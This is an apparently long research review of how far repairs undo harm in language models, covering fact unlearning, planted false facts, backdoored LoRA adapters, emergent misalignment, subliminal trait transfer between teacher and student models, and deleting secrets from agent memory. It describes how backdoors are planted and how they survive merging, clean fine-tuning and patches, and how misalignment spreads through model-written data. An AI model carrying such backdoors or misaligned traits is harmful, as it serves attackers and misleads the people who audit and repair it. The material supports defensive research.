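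In one case, a model no longer confidently affirmed that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. From these two claims, the judge inferred that the firm created the building. This is a reasonable guess, but a property company can employ many architects. A model that had never learned who designed the building might support the same guess, and the study did not include such a model for comparison.

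Another approach is to ask a question whose answer depends on the erased fact. If a model has forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, can it still say on which continent he held citizenship? Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on three models in this way, using six forms of reasoning. Their measure of forgetting is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

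so 100% means the model gets every question wrong, and a negative figure means it does better than before. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Elimination of alternatives | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72% | 83% | 33% | 89% |
| Task vector | 59% | 64% | 35% | 28% |
| PALU | 21% | 11% | 79% | 15% |
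| Attention shifting | 6% | −16% | 71% | −44% |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overlearns the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. PALU disrupts the opening words of the answer, and attention shifting makes the model give less weight to key words in the target material. Indirect questions don't always expose more of what remains than direct ones. Gradient ascent did better on chains of facts than on direct questions, so testing only those two forms would have missed its poor result on elimination questions. Some correct answers may also be guesses, since there are few continents and the name Louis Joseph sounds French. We can't tell how many were guesses without a control that was never exposed to the facts.

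Unlearning can also fail in a simpler way, by removing one wording of a claim and leaving others. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, collected 438 claims from 245 papers, some in computer science, some in medicine and some that journals later retracted. They prepared two sets of questions about the same claims, used one set for unlearning, and tested the model on both.

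With the computer science claims, one method reduced OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 94% to 58% on the questions targeted for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the other questions. The same method had a similar effect with the retracted papers, where accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on the targeted questions and from 85% to 78% on the others.

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting hardly carries over, but some of their results are less clear. When they unlearned the second set for the retracted papers instead, correct answers to the first set fell from 88% to 55%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another method applied to the first set lowered correct answers to the second from 76% to 13%. Most of the questions were multiple choice or gave two alternatives, so guessing should score well above 13%. The result looks more like avoiding the right answers than forgetting the claims. The model's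 score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65% to 51%.

### Cutting the paths to a fact

If supporting facts let a claim return, the obvious remedy is to remove some of them too. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a method called DUMIC that tries to remove as few as possible. It has three steps:

1. Search for chains of facts that connect the two ends of the target. The method asks the model for related facts, and also looks for related names in its intermediate layers that don't appear in its answers.
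2. Use another language model to discard chains that don't support the target, then keep the facts that the original model knows.
3. Give each remaining fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. This is known as a minimum cut.

Suppose the claim to erase is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. The model could infer this from their shared father, Arthur, or from their shared mother, Molly. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 for the link between Arthur and Ron, 0.7 for Arthur and Ginny, 0.8 for Molly and Ron, and 0.6 for Molly and Ginny. Removing both of Ginny's links blocks both inferences while keeping the total confidence of the removed links as low as possible, at 1.3. Removing all four links would bring that total to 3.0.

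The researchers tested this repair on 100 Harry Potter facts in two models with about 30 billion weights. The table shows the results for unlearning by gradient ascent. The path score runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (every known supporting chain is broken). "Nearby answers kept" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: path score | Qwen: nearby answers kept | Gemma4-31B: path score | Gemma: nearby answers kept | Gemma: reasoning test |
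|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Targets only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 71% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 75% | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |

Removing every supporting fact made Gemma useless, and the minimum cut avoided this. In Qwen, the cut caused nearly as much forgetting as full removal, but preserved nearby knowledge only slightly better. Across five unlearning methods, the cut changed 11% to 26% of Qwen's answers about nearby facts, 6 to 14 percentage points more than removing the targets alone. These figures exclude the supporting facts, so they don't count the true facts that the method removes on purpose.

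DUMIC can only cut the chains it finds. In Gemma, it found 1,376 usable chains, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794. It also became less effective as the number of targets grew, with the average path score in Qwen falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

### Conclusions that outlive a false claim

Changing a fact inside a model often leaves the facts that follow from it unchanged. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a test with 5,000 edited facts and 10 to 15 related questions for each. Methods that edit the weights were good at changing the fact itself but averaged less than 50% on the related questions. Errors can also return through text that a model wrote earlier. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) reports that after false details in model-written articles were replaced with vague references, complete false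 claims still turned up in later articles.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, traced how planted facts affected later decisions. The first part of their study tests only how the error spreads. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact, and trained matched controls on the true versions. Each model then played a game with eight city cards. It answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule chose the card that best fitted the answers. The rule could still choose the right card if one answer was wrong.

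When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital in 2.7% to 21.3% of cases, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls' answers did. The direct question therefore exaggerated the effect on decisions, but it could also miss an effect. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the false statements changed 63 correct choices to the planted one, and in 26 of those cases the model still gave the correct fact when asked directly.

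Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap with real misinformation. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire offences, and had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires said instead that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Out of 36 accounts of the fires, models trained on these posts mentioned arson arrests in 15, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed the other 8.

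As training continued, replies containing the false number fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But when the researchers used the models' figures to decide whether more than 50 or 100 people had been charged, wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Neutral training also led to 68 wrong decisions, so the posts explain only some of the errors.

In the second part of the study, Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair Qwen models that had learned false capitals by training them on the true ones. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% in the game after the same training.

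The poisoned models had largely lost the ability to answer the game's questions, including those whose answer was the same for the true and the false capital. They had not kept acting on the false capitals, which came up on only 25 of 825 boards. Models without the poison did much better, so the poisoning had a residual influence, but that influence was not a false conclusion that survived its premise. The effect also depended on how the models were poisoned. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Each version of this experiment had only three runs, and in other kinds of model the corrective training also harmed the clean controls.

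### When is it wrong to infer the claim again?

If a model correctly infers an erased claim from true facts that it learned independently, whether the repair has failed depends on its purpose. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing the effect of training data from preventing certain content in a model's output. Even a model retrained without a particular phone number may produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Deep unlearning is therefore stricter than the retraining standard. A model retrained without the statement that Beth is Ada's mother, but with the facts about Carl, would meet the retraining standard but fail the test for deep unlearning.

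The stricter test is right for secrets. If Ada's parentage is confidential, the harm comes from someone learning it, whether the model remembered it or worked it out. Preventing that harm may justify erasing the true fact that Carl and Beth are married.

For a poisoned claim, the retraining standard is enough. As with the note about the pumps, a conclusion that independent facts support should stay.

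A poisoned claim is usually false, however, so if the model infers it again, either a supporting fact is false or the inference is unreliable. The attacker may also have planted the false fact, in which case investigators need to find and remove it. An unreliable inference can produce the error without any attack. Suppose Ada's father, Carl, has a second wife, Beth, and someone planted the claim that Beth is Ada's mother. Even after a perfect repair, the model may make that mistake as often as a control model that never saw the claim, because a father's wife is usually the mother of his children. The remedy is to teach the model who Ada's mother is, because erasing the marriage would remove a true fact without correcting the mistake.

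## Does unplugging an adapter undo what it did?

Detaching an unmerged adapter restores the base model exactly, so the adapter is much easier to remove than a fact learned in training. Its influence can remain if someone has merged it into the base model or trained other models on its outputs.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights W. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular task, changes W itself. A LoRA adapter leaves W frozen and adds two small trainable matrices, A and B. The layer then computes

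y = (W + BA)x

Luong and Chen (2026) give the sizes of these matrices in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. If W has d rows and d columns, then A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The adapter's rank, r, is far smaller than d. Full fine-tuning adjusts d² numbers in this layer, while LoRA adjusts 2dr. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA adjusts 131,072. The software usually also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor, s.

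Adapters are easy to share because they are small. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* that an adapter for Llama-2-7B is about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model. People post adapters on public websites, and others download them with no way to tell from the weights whether someone has tampered with them.

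Training an adapter never changes W, so unplugging it means computing Wx again. The repaired model has the same weights as one that never had the adapter, so ε and δ are both zero in the definition of residual influence. However, unplugging the adapter does not change anything the model wrote while the adapter was attached.

### Merged and mixed adapters

Engineers often merge an adapter, which means calculating W + BA once and saving the result as the new W. This saves a little computation each time the model runs. If they kept a copy of the original W, they can restore it. Otherwise they have to subtract BA, which is reliable only if nothing else has changed since the merge.

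For example, a single weight might start at 1.00. Merging the adapter adds 0.20, which raises the weight to 1.20. Later training on other data lowers it by 0.05, to 1.15. Then someone discovers that the adapter was malicious and subtracts 0.20, which leaves 0.95.

The value 0.95 is right only if the later training would also have changed the weight by −0.05 without the adapter. But the training calculated that change from a model that contained the adapter. Suppose the best value for the new data is 1.00, and training moves the weight a quarter of the way there. With the adapter, the weight starts at 1.20 and changes by −0.05. A model that never had the adapter would start at 1.00 and stay there. Subtracting the adapter's full 0.20 gives 0.95 instead of 1.00 because the later training had already removed 0.05 of the adapter's effect, and the subtraction removes that part again.

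The result is 0.95 in both cases, so the engineer can't tell from the number whether the repair worked. To find out, the engineer would have to repeat the later training without the adapter. In a real model, the change to each weight also depends on the other weights, so the adapter can influence weights that it never modified.

Mixing several adapters causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues combine a good adapter (1) and a bad one (2) by adding their matrices before multiplying. In their notation, which puts A first, the new weights are

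W + (A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) = W + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

Subtracting the bad adapter's own product, A₂B₂, leaves the two mixed terms, A₁B₂ and A₂B₁. If each matrix is a single number, with A₁ = 0.5, B₁ = 0.4, A₂ = 0.3 and B₂ = 0.2, the mixture adds 0.48 to the weight. Subtracting A₂B₂, which is 0.06, leaves 0.42, but the good adapter alone would have added 0.20. The safe repair is to start again from the original W and the good adapter's file. Subtraction does work with some other ways of mixing adapters, which add up the finished products.

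Merging a backdoored adapter with a clean one does not remove the backdoor. Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B with a backdoor that made the model mention Amazon in 92.5% of its answers to questions about OpenAI. After they merged this adapter with a clean one for programming, the rate was still 80%. When the programming adapter carried the backdoor instead, the merged model mentioned Amazon in 55% of answers.

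A defensive adapter, trained on normal answers to questions about the trigger, reduced the rate from 92.5% to 75%, and doubling its training data reduced the rate further. Deleting only the part of the bad adapter that modifies the model's feed-forward layers cut the rate to 35% without lowering the model's mathematics score. Neither repair removed the backdoor completely, and the defensive adapter also required knowing the trigger.

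People try such repairs because a malicious adapter can be useful. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to solve school mathematics problems, but poisoned 5% of the training data so that the model complied with harmful requests containing a trigger. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time on average, and 78.4% after the researchers trained the adapter further on clean data.

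Their own patch lowered the average to 39.0%, while accuracy on the mathematics problems fell only from 72.3% to 70.3%. The patch changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. It compares how the model represents harmful and harmless requests with and without the adapter, and uses the difference to push the activations towards refusal. The patch doesn't change the adapter's weights, so the backdoor is still in the adapter file. Unplugging the adapter would remove the backdoor completely, but it would also remove the mathematical skill.

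### A backdoor in the base model

The malicious part can also be the base model, with a clean adapter on top. Someone who downloads a base model might hope that training an adapter on their own clean data will overwrite any backdoor. Luong and Chen tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. They planted a backdoor in each model by training it on 1,500 poisoned examples, until the trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Then they trained each model on clean data for one of three tasks: judging film reviews, judging product reviews, or deciding whether sentences are grammatical.

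The table shows how often the rare letter string "mn", used as the trigger, still produced the attacker's answer afterwards. RoRA is Luong and Chen's proposed remedy.

| Model and task | Ordinary adapter | Full fine-tuning | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 99.7% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 99.7% | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 100% | 33.7% | 2.3% |
| BERT, product reviews | 92.6% | 43.2% | 2.7% |
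| RoBERTa, product reviews | 99.9% | 46.1% | 7.3% |
| LLaMA, product reviews | 100% | 99.6% | 4.4% |
| BERT, grammar | 100% | 99.6% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa, grammar | 100% | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA, grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

Clean training through an ordinary adapter hardly affected the backdoor. Full fine-tuning often weakened it but had almost no effect in the grammar task, so being able to change every weight is not enough either. Full fine-tuning may have had so little effect there partly because the researchers had planted the grammar models' backdoor using film reviews, which have little to do with grammar training.

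#### Why ordinary adapters fail

Many researchers had blamed the adapter's low rank, which limits the kinds of change it can make. Luong and Chen argue that the main problem is that the change is too weak and points in the wrong direction. They analyse a model with a single layer, and compare how strongly the base model and the adapter push its answer when the trigger is present. The right answer wins if

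s · (ρ_clean − ρ_trigger) · σ_BA > ρ_backdoor · σ_W

The right side describes the backdoor. σ_W is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch an input, and ρ_backdoor, between 0 and 1, measures how much of that strength the trigger directs towards the attacker's answer. The left side describes the adapter, with its scaling factor s and its own largest stretch factor, σ_BA. ρ_clean measures how well the adapter pushes towards the right answer on normal inputs, and ρ_trigger measures how much the trigger can disturb that push.

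Suppose that W stretches inputs up to 20 times as much as BA does, and that ρ_backdoor is 0.5, ρ_clean is 0.6 and ρ_trigger is 0.1. Then s has to be more than 20, whereas common settings are 1 or 2. In the real models, BA was also far weaker than W. Increasing s after training eventually suppressed the backdoor, but at a factor of 128 it also made the model less accurate on normal inputs.

RoRA randomly switches off a tenth of the base weights during training, so the adapter has to learn the task without relying on what the base model has already learned. It also penalises the adapter for overlapping with the main directions of W, which may include those that respond to the trigger. After training, it scales up the adapter in each layer until its largest singular value matches that of W.

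RoRA worked well against the "mn" trigger, and some of the low figures in the table may reflect ordinary mistakes, since a model without a backdoor also misjudges some reviews. RoRA did less well when the trigger was a whole sentence, which still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa on the grammar task. The share of base weights switched off also matters. In LLaMA, switching off 5% instead of 10% left "mn" working 54% of the time on film reviews.

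RoRA leaves the poisoned base weights W unchanged. Luong and Chen aim to overpower the backdoor with the adapter rather than cancel it. If someone later unplugs the RoRA adapter, or attaches a different adapter to the same base model, the backdoor returns at full strength.

### Undoing misalignment with good data

Good data seems to counteract emergent misalignment much faster. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance and then suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

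One experiment tested whether misalignment can be reversed by taking a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and training it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers in the main test counted as misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

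On a broader set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour became less common, but after 180 steps some were still more common than before the bad training. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Good data from another field may therefore stop the bad behaviour from spreading without undoing what the bad examples taught directly. This fits Dubiński and colleagues' finding that misalignment can return when a prompt resembles the original bad examples.

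In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested reversal more widely, combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They made a good and a bad training set for each of the 12 combinations. Good data from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination's bad data had caused it.

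Part of the apparent ease of reversal comes from a difference in answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they returned to the bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, training on the bad advice could misalign the model again.

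It is unclear how much this changes, because Rao and colleagues conclude that the rapid reversal largely disappears when the lengths match but also report that the model still realigned soon after the correction. The lasting protection against bad data clearly disappeared. They studied one model and mostly one kind of advice, so their results don't refute the reversal in GPT-4o, but they show that a repair can look more durable than it is.

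In the experiments by Rao and colleagues, unplugging the adapter would have removed the bad training entirely. Corrective training is for cases where unplugging an adapter can't do this, because the bad training changed the base weights or someone has merged the adapter into them. It is also for cases where the adapter is too useful to give up.

### What the adapter's outputs teach other models

Companies often use one model's outputs to train another. If a teacher model had a malicious adapter attached when it wrote the training data, its student may have learned from the adapter without loading it. Filtering the data for bad content may not prevent this, because of subliminal learning. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, this effect let the German-speaking model pass on its habit through lists of numbers.

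Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described the effect, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, through an instruction or fine-tuning.
2. Have it write material unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers.
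3. Filter out anything that refers to the trait or has the wrong format.
4. Train a student on what is left, starting from the same base model as the teacher, and ask it for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the model had before this training. Cloud and colleagues also found that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

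It helps to see why the subject of the data matters so little. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. If the teacher is a base model with an adapter, d is simply BA. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η · JᵀJd, where η is the step size. Multiplying this movement by d shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

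dᵀ · (η · JᵀJd) = η · ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Cloud and colleagues of a similar result. The argument covers only small steps from a shared starting point, and it doesn't establish how far the student moves or whether that is enough to change its behaviour.

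#### The same effect in ordinary sentences

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through ordinary language when the meaning stays the same. They told a teacher model, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They trained a student model on 10,000 of the paraphrases and compared it with a control trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

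The student's preference for dolphins rose 19.1 percentage points above the control's, and for eagles 11.1 points. The effect was small for elephants (2.6) and wolves (2.1), and not statistically significant for owls. In another version of the experiment, the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them, such as a sentence calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, although someone reading the training data would expect it to fall.

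#### From a misaligned adapter to its students

Askin and colleagues studied something more serious than favourite animals. Their teachers were base models with adapters trained on bad advice. Students started from the same base model without the adapter and learned from the teacher in one of three ways. Some trained on the teacher's answers. Others learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. The rest wrote their own answers, and the teacher only scored the words. For the first two methods, the researchers filtered out answers that looked misaligned.

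These are the shares of misaligned answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The teachers averaged 83.3% and the base model 6.7%.

| Training questions | Teacher's answers | Teacher's full probabilities | Teacher's scores for the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mix of subjects | 57.6% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.6% | 31.8% | 24.5% |

Misalignment passed to the students even when they trained only on text they had written themselves. In another test, the students learned the teacher's probabilities for textbook answers to the mathematics problems, which neither model had written, and still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. The much higher rates for the broad mix suggest that the content of the data matters too. Some subtly bad advice may have passed the filter, though that explanation is less plausible for mathematics.

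None of the studies cited here unplugs a teacher's adapter and then tests the students that teacher has already trained. Unplugging the adapter could not change those students directly, because their weights are in separate files. It is still unclear how much harm would remain in practice, for example when the teacher's outputs are only part of a student's training data.

Unplugging the adapter might still help if the students keep learning from the repaired teacher. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, and all three methods brought the students close to the base model's level. But those students had become misaligned by training directly on bad examples, so the experiment does not show whether the same repair works on misalignment learned from a teacher.

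### Does the trait fade over several generations?

A student model can become a teacher in turn, so how far a bad adapter's influence could spread depends on whether a trait then grows or fades. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on documents written by the previous model. A trait became stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with four models. Some of these cases depended on the amount of data, as the trait grew with 30 sampled documents but held steady or faded with 50. Vo and colleagues summarise the wider results for seven traits in the same way, and add that in the rare runs where a trait grew, the model's writing got worse.

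The documents in that study could express the trait openly. Vo and colleagues studied the subliminal version over ten generations. They trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that favoured owls, then had the model continue lists of numbers and kept only answers without words. Each new generation was a fresh copy of the base model trained on the previous generation's numbers, so only the first teacher had the owl adapter.

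The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% by the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. So the original adapter's effect persisted through ten generations of students, none of which had contained it. The researchers ran three such chains and had picked two of the three teachers because most of their number lists passed the filter, so the trait may fade faster in other chains.

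The tenth generation also shows how an audit that only asks a model questions could miss the trait. The researchers had trained every student with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. When they left that prompt blank, the tenth-generation students did not mention owls once in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted from the base model's in the same direction as the first teachers'. The researchers then greatly amplified the average shift in a tenth-generation student and added it to an untouched base model's activations. With a blank prompt, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, while the same procedure with a control student produced no mentions.

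### How general is subliminal learning?

The most widely agreed limit is that the teacher and student usually need the same base model. Nature Asia gives the example of GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. It also reports the researchers' caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this limit in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. They found that telling a teacher model to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that a student model trained on numbers the teacher wrote learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed on. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned vector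 removed more than half of the trait from its behaviour.

This explains failures between models, because different models represent the same concept with different vectors. It also explains some failures within one model. For four of 16 animals, the vector could not make the model favour the animal at all, and the preference for those four did not pass to students either.

The effect varies widely even when the teacher and student share a base model. In September 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with three models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. In Qwen, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control.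 But students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect also appeared with chess moves instead of numbers, though it was usually weaker.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, go further and argue that the effect comes from how researchers train the students. It is strongest at a middle LoRA rank. Vo and colleagues report that the effect in Nief and colleagues' study peaked at rank 8 for cats and 64 for owls, and disappeared when all the student's weights were trainable. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect often vanishes if the test prompt differs from the training prompts, but when the signal was strong, standard chat formatting was sometimes enough to bring it out.

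Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only when students trained through adapters, but the two groups disagree about whether to call this an artifact. In Blank and colleagues' account, the student does learn the teacher's vector, and training all the weights makes this learning weaker and less consistent. The results with GPT-4.1 models cannot settle the disagreement, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service changes the weights.

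The dispute matters less than it might seem for tracing the effects of a bad adapter. Adapters are a common way to train models, so even an effect limited to them could reach many students. The students most at risk share the teacher's base model and also learned through adapters. Other students may be at risk too. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) in which a trait passed between models with different architectures when the training data was ordinary language instead of numbers.

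## What survives in an agent's memory after a record is deleted?

An agent's long-term memory is usually text in a database outside the model, so an operator can delete a record without changing any weights. But the agent may already have written other records based on it. Other messages in the memory may also contain enough information to work out the deleted record's contents.

### How an agent's memory grows

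Agents write much of their long-term memory themselves. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how this works in mem0, an open-source memory system. When new messages arrive, the software searches the memory for related records and puts them in the model's context along with the messages. The model then writes new records, such as facts ("Alice moved to Lyon"), corrections to older facts, or a summary of the session. Later searches retrieve these records in turn, so they are in the context when the model writes newer ones.

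To measure this, the researchers replayed 128 sessions from long conversations between two people. A model with 1.5 billion weights wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. The researchers had planted 35 secrets in the conversations, and the model copied 14 of them exactly into those memories. A model with 7 billion weights, tested on more conversations, copied 60 of 71. Deleting the original messages leaves all of these copies in memory.

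A derived memory may also depend on far more text than it repeats. When the 1.5-billion-weight model wrote a memory, its context held about 25 earlier items on average. Some of these were summaries, so the average memory could be traced back to 167 different turns.

Rewriting can change a claim as well as copy it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

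The memory software may keep copies too. Ameur and colleagues gave mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for memories about the subjects of those secrets and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files on disk. One reason is that mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table, where anyone who obtains the files can read it.

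### Comparing a deleted secret with one the agent never saw

Saleh and colleagues' AfterDeleteBench compares an agent that saw a made-up secret code with a control agent that never saw it. Both agents use the same model and background records. The benchmark's software combines each agent's records into a summary, then deletes the message containing the code but keeps the summary. A tester then asks both agents for the code, and only an exact match counts as recovery.

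When asked a single direct question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the deleted code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 cases with different names and wording. Agents that had never seen the code gave it in none of the 400 cases. When the memory had no summaries, deleting the message reduced recovery of the code to zero, so the leak came from the summaries.

These summaries were word-for-word copies of the records, so the two-thirds figure measures how often the model answered from text in its context, not how often a real summary would preserve a secret. The figure also averages very different cases. In a quarter of them, the code was split across separate records, and the model never put the parts together. In the rest, it gave the code 72% to 100% of the time, depending on how the records presented it.

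The researchers then tested whether agents could assemble a code from its parts when the rule for joining them was public. Each code consisted of a region, a word and a number, which the researchers stored separately with labels. The complete code no longer appeared in the memory, yet three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases, while the never-exposed controls again scored zero. When the researchers left out the number, no agent could give the full code, but the agents still revealed the region and the word in 66% to 100% of cases.

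The scoring method could hide a leak completely. In one version of the test, the instructions specified one answer format, but the scoring software checked for another. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the deletion had worked, because Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium both scored zero. Their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively.

AfterDeleteBench shows that deleting a record can leave its content recoverable, but it gives little idea of how often this happens in practice. The secrets were artificial strings, the models were small, and the benchmark's own software built the memory. It also didn't test agents that kept the original record, so the results don't show how much the deletion reduced recovery.

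### Deleting everything written from a record

In AfterDeleteBench, removing or rebuilding every summary made from the deleted message reduced recovery to zero. The software could do this because it had a complete record of which messages went into each summary. When a language model writes the memories, nobody can be sure which parts of its context it used.

Ameur and colleagues assume that a model may have used everything in its context when it derived a memory. Their system, LinEra, therefore encrypts each derived memory with a key computed from the keys of everything in that context. Destroying the key to one message makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including those derived through other memories. This also works on backups, without anyone having to find the copies.

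The researchers tested LinEra against an attacker who obtains all the files and current keys after the user asks the agent to forget the 35 planted secrets. After ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover something about each of the 35. When each item had its own key and the operator destroyed only the keys to the original messages, 22 secrets still leaked. Some leaked as exact codes, but for others the attacker could learn only the subject, such as the existence of a door code. With LinEra, none leaked. A less cautious version of LinEra, which counted only the three most similar items in the context as sources, leaked the subjects of three secrets.

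This caution also destroys many harmless memories. If a memory draws on f turns and users delete a random share p of all turns, the chance that it survives is about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of turns are deleted, a memory that draws on 4 turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that draws on 100 turns has a 37% chance. In the test with the 7-billion-parameter model, memories written from whole sessions and earlier summaries drew on an average of 182 turns, and deleting 1% of turns erased 73% of these memories. When the model wrote each memory from only four turns, without looking at earlier memories, the same deletion rate erased 3.8% of memories.

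Losing so many session memories roughly halved the score for the agent's answers, from 27.8 to 13.8 on a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the correct answer. The score returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost memories from the surviving messages. With memories written from four turns at a time, the score started higher, at 31.8, and fell only to 30.7 after the deletion.

### Secrets that other messages imply

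LinEra can't remove information that other messages also provide. In Zhang and colleagues' MemCut benchmark, where other messages imply every secret, the researchers tried three levels of deletion with five memory designs and four models:

| Deleted material | Secrets still recoverable |
|---|---|
| The message stating the secret and anything written from it | 85–99% |
| The same, plus the ten messages a search ranks closest to the user's request | 48–86% |
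| The same as the first level, plus ten messages a language model picks from the top twenty | 39–76% |

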